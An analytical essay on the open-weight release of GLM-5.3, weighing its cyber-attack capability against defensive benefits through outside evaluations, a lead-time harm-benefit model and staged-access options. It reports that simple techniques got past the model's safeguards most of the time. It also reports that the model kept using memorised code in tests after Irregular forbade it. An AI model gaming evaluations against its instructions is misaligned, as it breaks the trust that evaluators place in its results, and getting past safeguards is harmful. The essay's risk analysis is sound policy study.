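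GLM-5.3 brought a big improvement in turning software flaws into working attacks, but a small one in finding them. It was only 4.5 points better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws, and just over one point better than an August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, so defenders who want to find and fix flaws already had good open tools. Defenders also build working attacks to learn which of many flaws to fix first, but attackers can't do without them. Within cybersecurity, the release therefore probably raised harmful capability more than useful capability.

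A developer who looked only at the general index would have concluded that Kimi K3 was comparable. Thinking Machines' broader assessment of Inkling, which tested dangerous skills directly, would have been more likely to reveal the difference.

### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI, part of NIST, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported a similar lag for the earlier model. GLM-5.3's jump therefore looks like a delayed version of the one closed models made in April. If so, open developers and governments can anticipate some thresholds several months ahead.

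Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to vetted organisations since April because of the model's hacking skills. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

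Four successes are weak evidence on their own. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good, all four would go to GLM-5.3 by chance about one time in 16. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Japan's AI Safety Institute provides stronger evidence, though it nearly reached the opposite result. In early October it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then gave GLM-5.3 the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, scored from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) attributes the low score to 32 tasks on which GLM-5.3 never submitted any work to the scoring tool.

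The institute changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the models' reasoning, then tested both again.

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

If the two GLM models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would have about a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight of the most severe results. The new average is also close to Z.ai's own figure of 54.4%, or 8.7 out of 16. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. Running all 41 tasks once cost the Japanese institute about $679.

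A developer who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than an existing open model, and that releasing it would add no risk. The tests could also overstate the danger, because they used known flaws, which may have appeared in GLM-5.3's training data, and ran on one part of a browser without the protections around it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model used memorised code in about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs examined by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The model kept doing so in separate tests where Irregular had forbidden it. Memorised code helps less with software the model has never seen.

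Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks that required the model to plan and carry out several stages across a network. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical.

The results suggest a large advance among open models that still left them well behind the best closed models. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached ExploitBench's most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 reached it on seven tasks in the Japanese test.

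### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders and had some evidence for this. It reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of these flaws as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high. The affected projects included the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers.

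These benefits are large, but Z.ai achieved them before it published the weights, and it could have continued scanning other people's code while keeping the model on its own servers. They are therefore benefits of building GLM-5.3, not marginal benefits of publishing its weights. Defenders can also do a lot without open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

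Publishing the weights does help defenders whom such programmes leave out. A bank may be unwilling to send its code to a company in Beijing or San Francisco. A closed model may refuse a security team's requests, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated an attack on its own systems. Open models can also be cheaper to use. On Artificial Analysis's general tasks, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34. Cheap open models can also hold down what closed developers charge.

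Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. If a developer publishes the weights before then, criminals can use the model to look for the same flaws. Defenders therefore benefit more, and the release does less harm, if they scan for flaws and fix them before the developer publishes the weights.

### The dispute over what followed

Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3 on September 29, a month after the model's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that the release would "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given a similar warning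 in August.

Nathan Lambert disagreed in a post on October 6. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview alarming in April, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing problem. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) likewise reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6.

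Later that month, a wave of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult changes software companies would have to make. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, but still thought some warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's comment in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

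Lambert discusses a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. The model built a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Anthropic's researchers had obtained a similar result with another popular browser, and the researcher who ran that test spent less than an hour on it. Lambert points out that a working attack is only one step towards harm, because a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. However, building the attack was the step that used to require a rare expert.

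### What a few months of observation can show

The weights had been available for about 40 days when Lambert wrote his first post. If attacks that investigators could trace to GLM-5.3 happened at random at a rate of 2.25 a month, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time:

chance of no traceable attack = e^(−2.25 × 40/30) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

The lack of attributed attacks is good evidence against a rate much higher than two a month, but only for attacks that someone noticed and traced. If investigators can identify the model in one attack out of ten, the true rate could have been over 20 a month. Intruders can also stay hidden for months. Criminals may not adopt the best open model immediately, as the break-ins at South Korean banks suggest.

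Black October is no easier to interpret, because defenders with access to closed models may have found most of the flaws in that wave of disclosures. To measure GLM-5.3's marginal effect, an analyst would need to know how many attacks and disclosures there would have been without it, which is hard to estimate because closed models were improving at the same time.

The first months contradicted the most extreme prediction, that an open model of this kind would cripple digital infrastructure almost at once. But they don't support Lambert's further claim about April. Between April and late August, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. If the world coped with GLM-5.3 partly because of that work, then Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back contributed to the calm that Lambert cites as evidence against that decision.

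### Lead time

Lead time is how long it would take someone else to release an equally capable open model. It limits what a developer can achieve by waiting, because waiting makes no difference once a rival has released an equal model.

Suppose that an open model of a certain capability causes harm at a rate of 12 units a month to begin with, and that this rate halves every four months as defenders adapt. It also brings a steady 10 units of benefit a month. Defenders can already use similar closed models, so they adapt at the same speed whether or not the developer publishes. If the developer waits d months and nobody else publishes first:

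harm avoided = (12 × 4 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−d/4))

benefit forgone = 10 × d

| Developer's delay | Rival's release | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | 5.7 | 5 |
| Four months | None | 34.6 | 40 |
| Four months | After two months | 20.3 | 20 |

With no rival, delaying the release by four months reduces the net benefit by 5.4 units. If a rival publishes an equal model after two months, the same delay roughly breaks even. The delay does slightly better with a rival because it still avoids the harm of the early months, when harm is greatest, and the rival's model restores the benefit in the later months.

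The best delay is a little over one month. After that, the harm rate is below 10 units a month, so each further month of waiting forgoes more benefit than the harm it avoids. When lead time is zero, waiting changes neither the harm nor the benefit, as in the symmetry argument.

These results depend on how fast harm declines. If defenders could not adapt at all, as might be true for some biological weapons, waiting four months would avoid 48 units of harm and give up 40 units of benefit, and each further month of waiting would be worth it. If defenders began to adapt only after the weights came out, waiting would postpone the harm without reducing the total.

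It is hard to predict how long a new model will stay ahead, but past releases give some idea. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GLM-5.3 in coding about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In late October, AsiaOne was still reporting the US assessment that GLM-5.3 was the best open model for cyber tasks, so its lead there had probably lasted about two months by then. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, nearly five months before an open model with similar skills was available.

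The lag between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to lead time for a developer at the closed frontier that is considering an open release. A developer only slightly ahead of other open models should usually expect a much shorter lead, and would be wise to plan for a range of dates when another open model might catch up.

### How chip rules could lengthen lead times

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited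 in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

In the example, suppose the rule pushes the rival's release back from two months to four. The developer's four-month delay now avoids 34.6 units of harm instead of 20.3, and forgoes 40 units of benefit instead of 20. The extra two months therefore avoid 14.3 units of harm and forgo 20 units of benefit. If harm did not decline, they would avoid 24 units of harm and forgo the same benefit. A longer lead time makes the developer's decision more important but does not determine which decision is right.

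The rule may do less than Moonshot's forecast suggests. It does not slow Amazon or Mistral, which could publish the next leading open model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights are free to download under a permissive licence. Anyone with enough chips for that training could also attempt the same without building a new base model.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in a model's development, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Restricting chips is more promising than restricting finished weights, since developers need chips to train a model before they can release it. But restricting chips slows useful open models along with dangerous ones.

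### The case for publishing at the frontier

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives the most direct defence of releases like GLM-5.3. It objects to what it describes as a growing consensus among American companies to publish models behind the frontier and charge for access to the best ones. It argues that if the best models become necessary for much of the economy, people will depend on a few companies whose systems they can't inspect or adapt. It concludes that governments should allow open releases by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of a risk that measures with fewer downsides can't reduce.

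Events in 2026 strengthened the worry about dependence. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. A company that had downloaded an open model's weights could have kept using it.

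Even if everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5, it matters whether that happens before or after hospitals have fixed their software. A commentary published by Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. Better security is worth having whatever developers publish, but the argument that withholding models is futile leaves out the value of delay.

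An essay in AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That claim was hard to defend a year later, at least for cyberattacks, because GLM-5.3 could build working ones by itself. The essay favors evidence over speculation, and by that standard there is now some support for caution about models with this ability. It also accepts that developers may be unable to withdraw a model if they discover a dangerous ability after release, and suggests that governments could require outside evaluations beforehand.

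### The case for caution

The best reason for caution is that a developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release. A developer could easily publish a dangerous model by mistake. In the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3, for example, a few software settings hid most of the model's ability.

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and favours caution, with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and wants more American open models. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic benefits when customers pay for closed models and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so their arguments need the same checking as Z.ai's benchmark scores.

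### Choosing how to publish

Releasing a model immediately makes sense when it crosses no threshold for harm, or when a rival is about to release an equally capable one. GLM-5.3 was a poor candidate for immediate release, but GLM-5.2 was a fairly good one because it was much more useful than earlier open models and still could not build advanced attacks.

Staged access means letting vetted users work with a model before anyone can download it. Suppose these users produce 3 of the 10 units of monthly benefit in the lead-time example. A four-month delay then loses only 28 units of benefit and avoids 34.6 units of harm, so waiting becomes worthwhile. If the vetted users' work also made harm halve in three months instead of four during the delay, the harm avoided would rise to about 42 units.

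Staged access has drawbacks that these figures don't include. Big technology companies are more likely to get early access than volunteers who maintain an obscure but important program. The developer also has to choose fairly between applicants, keep the weights secure, and decide when to end the restrictions so that they don't become permanent. One option is to end them once maintainers have fixed most of the serious flaws that early users found.

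Some stages also disappear once the weights are public. When GLM-5.3 launched, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would offer its most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Z.ai could enforce that rule on its own servers, but it acknowledged that it would not control how people modified or used the weights after their release.

Reducing a model's dangerous knowledge before release could let people use it without waiting. This works best where few ordinary users need that knowledge, as with parts of virology. In cybersecurity, removing the ability to find flaws would also remove much of what defenders want. Z.ai could have left out some of the training that rewarded cyber skills, but its model's ability to build attacks improved more than the company had planned, so part of that ability may have come from learning to code well. Only a comparison of models trained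 with and without the cyber tasks could show how large that part is. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also try to put back the training that was left out.

The most cautious option is to publish only after other open models have caught up. The release then adds little risk, but also little benefit beyond, for example, lower cost or a different licence. If the lead time in the example were a year, waiting would avoid about 61 units of harm but forgo 120 of benefit, so it isn't worthwhile when the harm fades this quickly. For a biological threat that doesn't fade, the same wait would avoid 144 units of harm. In either case, a developer who expects to be overtaken within weeks gives up little by waiting. However, this option only works if some other developer is willing to publish first.

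Z.ai was right to stage access to GLM-5.3, but two weeks was probably too short. That was enough for safety tests, but hardly enough for the maintainers of 269 projects to fix over two thousand flaws and for users to install the fixes. No other open model seems to have matched GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities for about two months after its release, so a delay of one or two months could have given defenders a real advantage.
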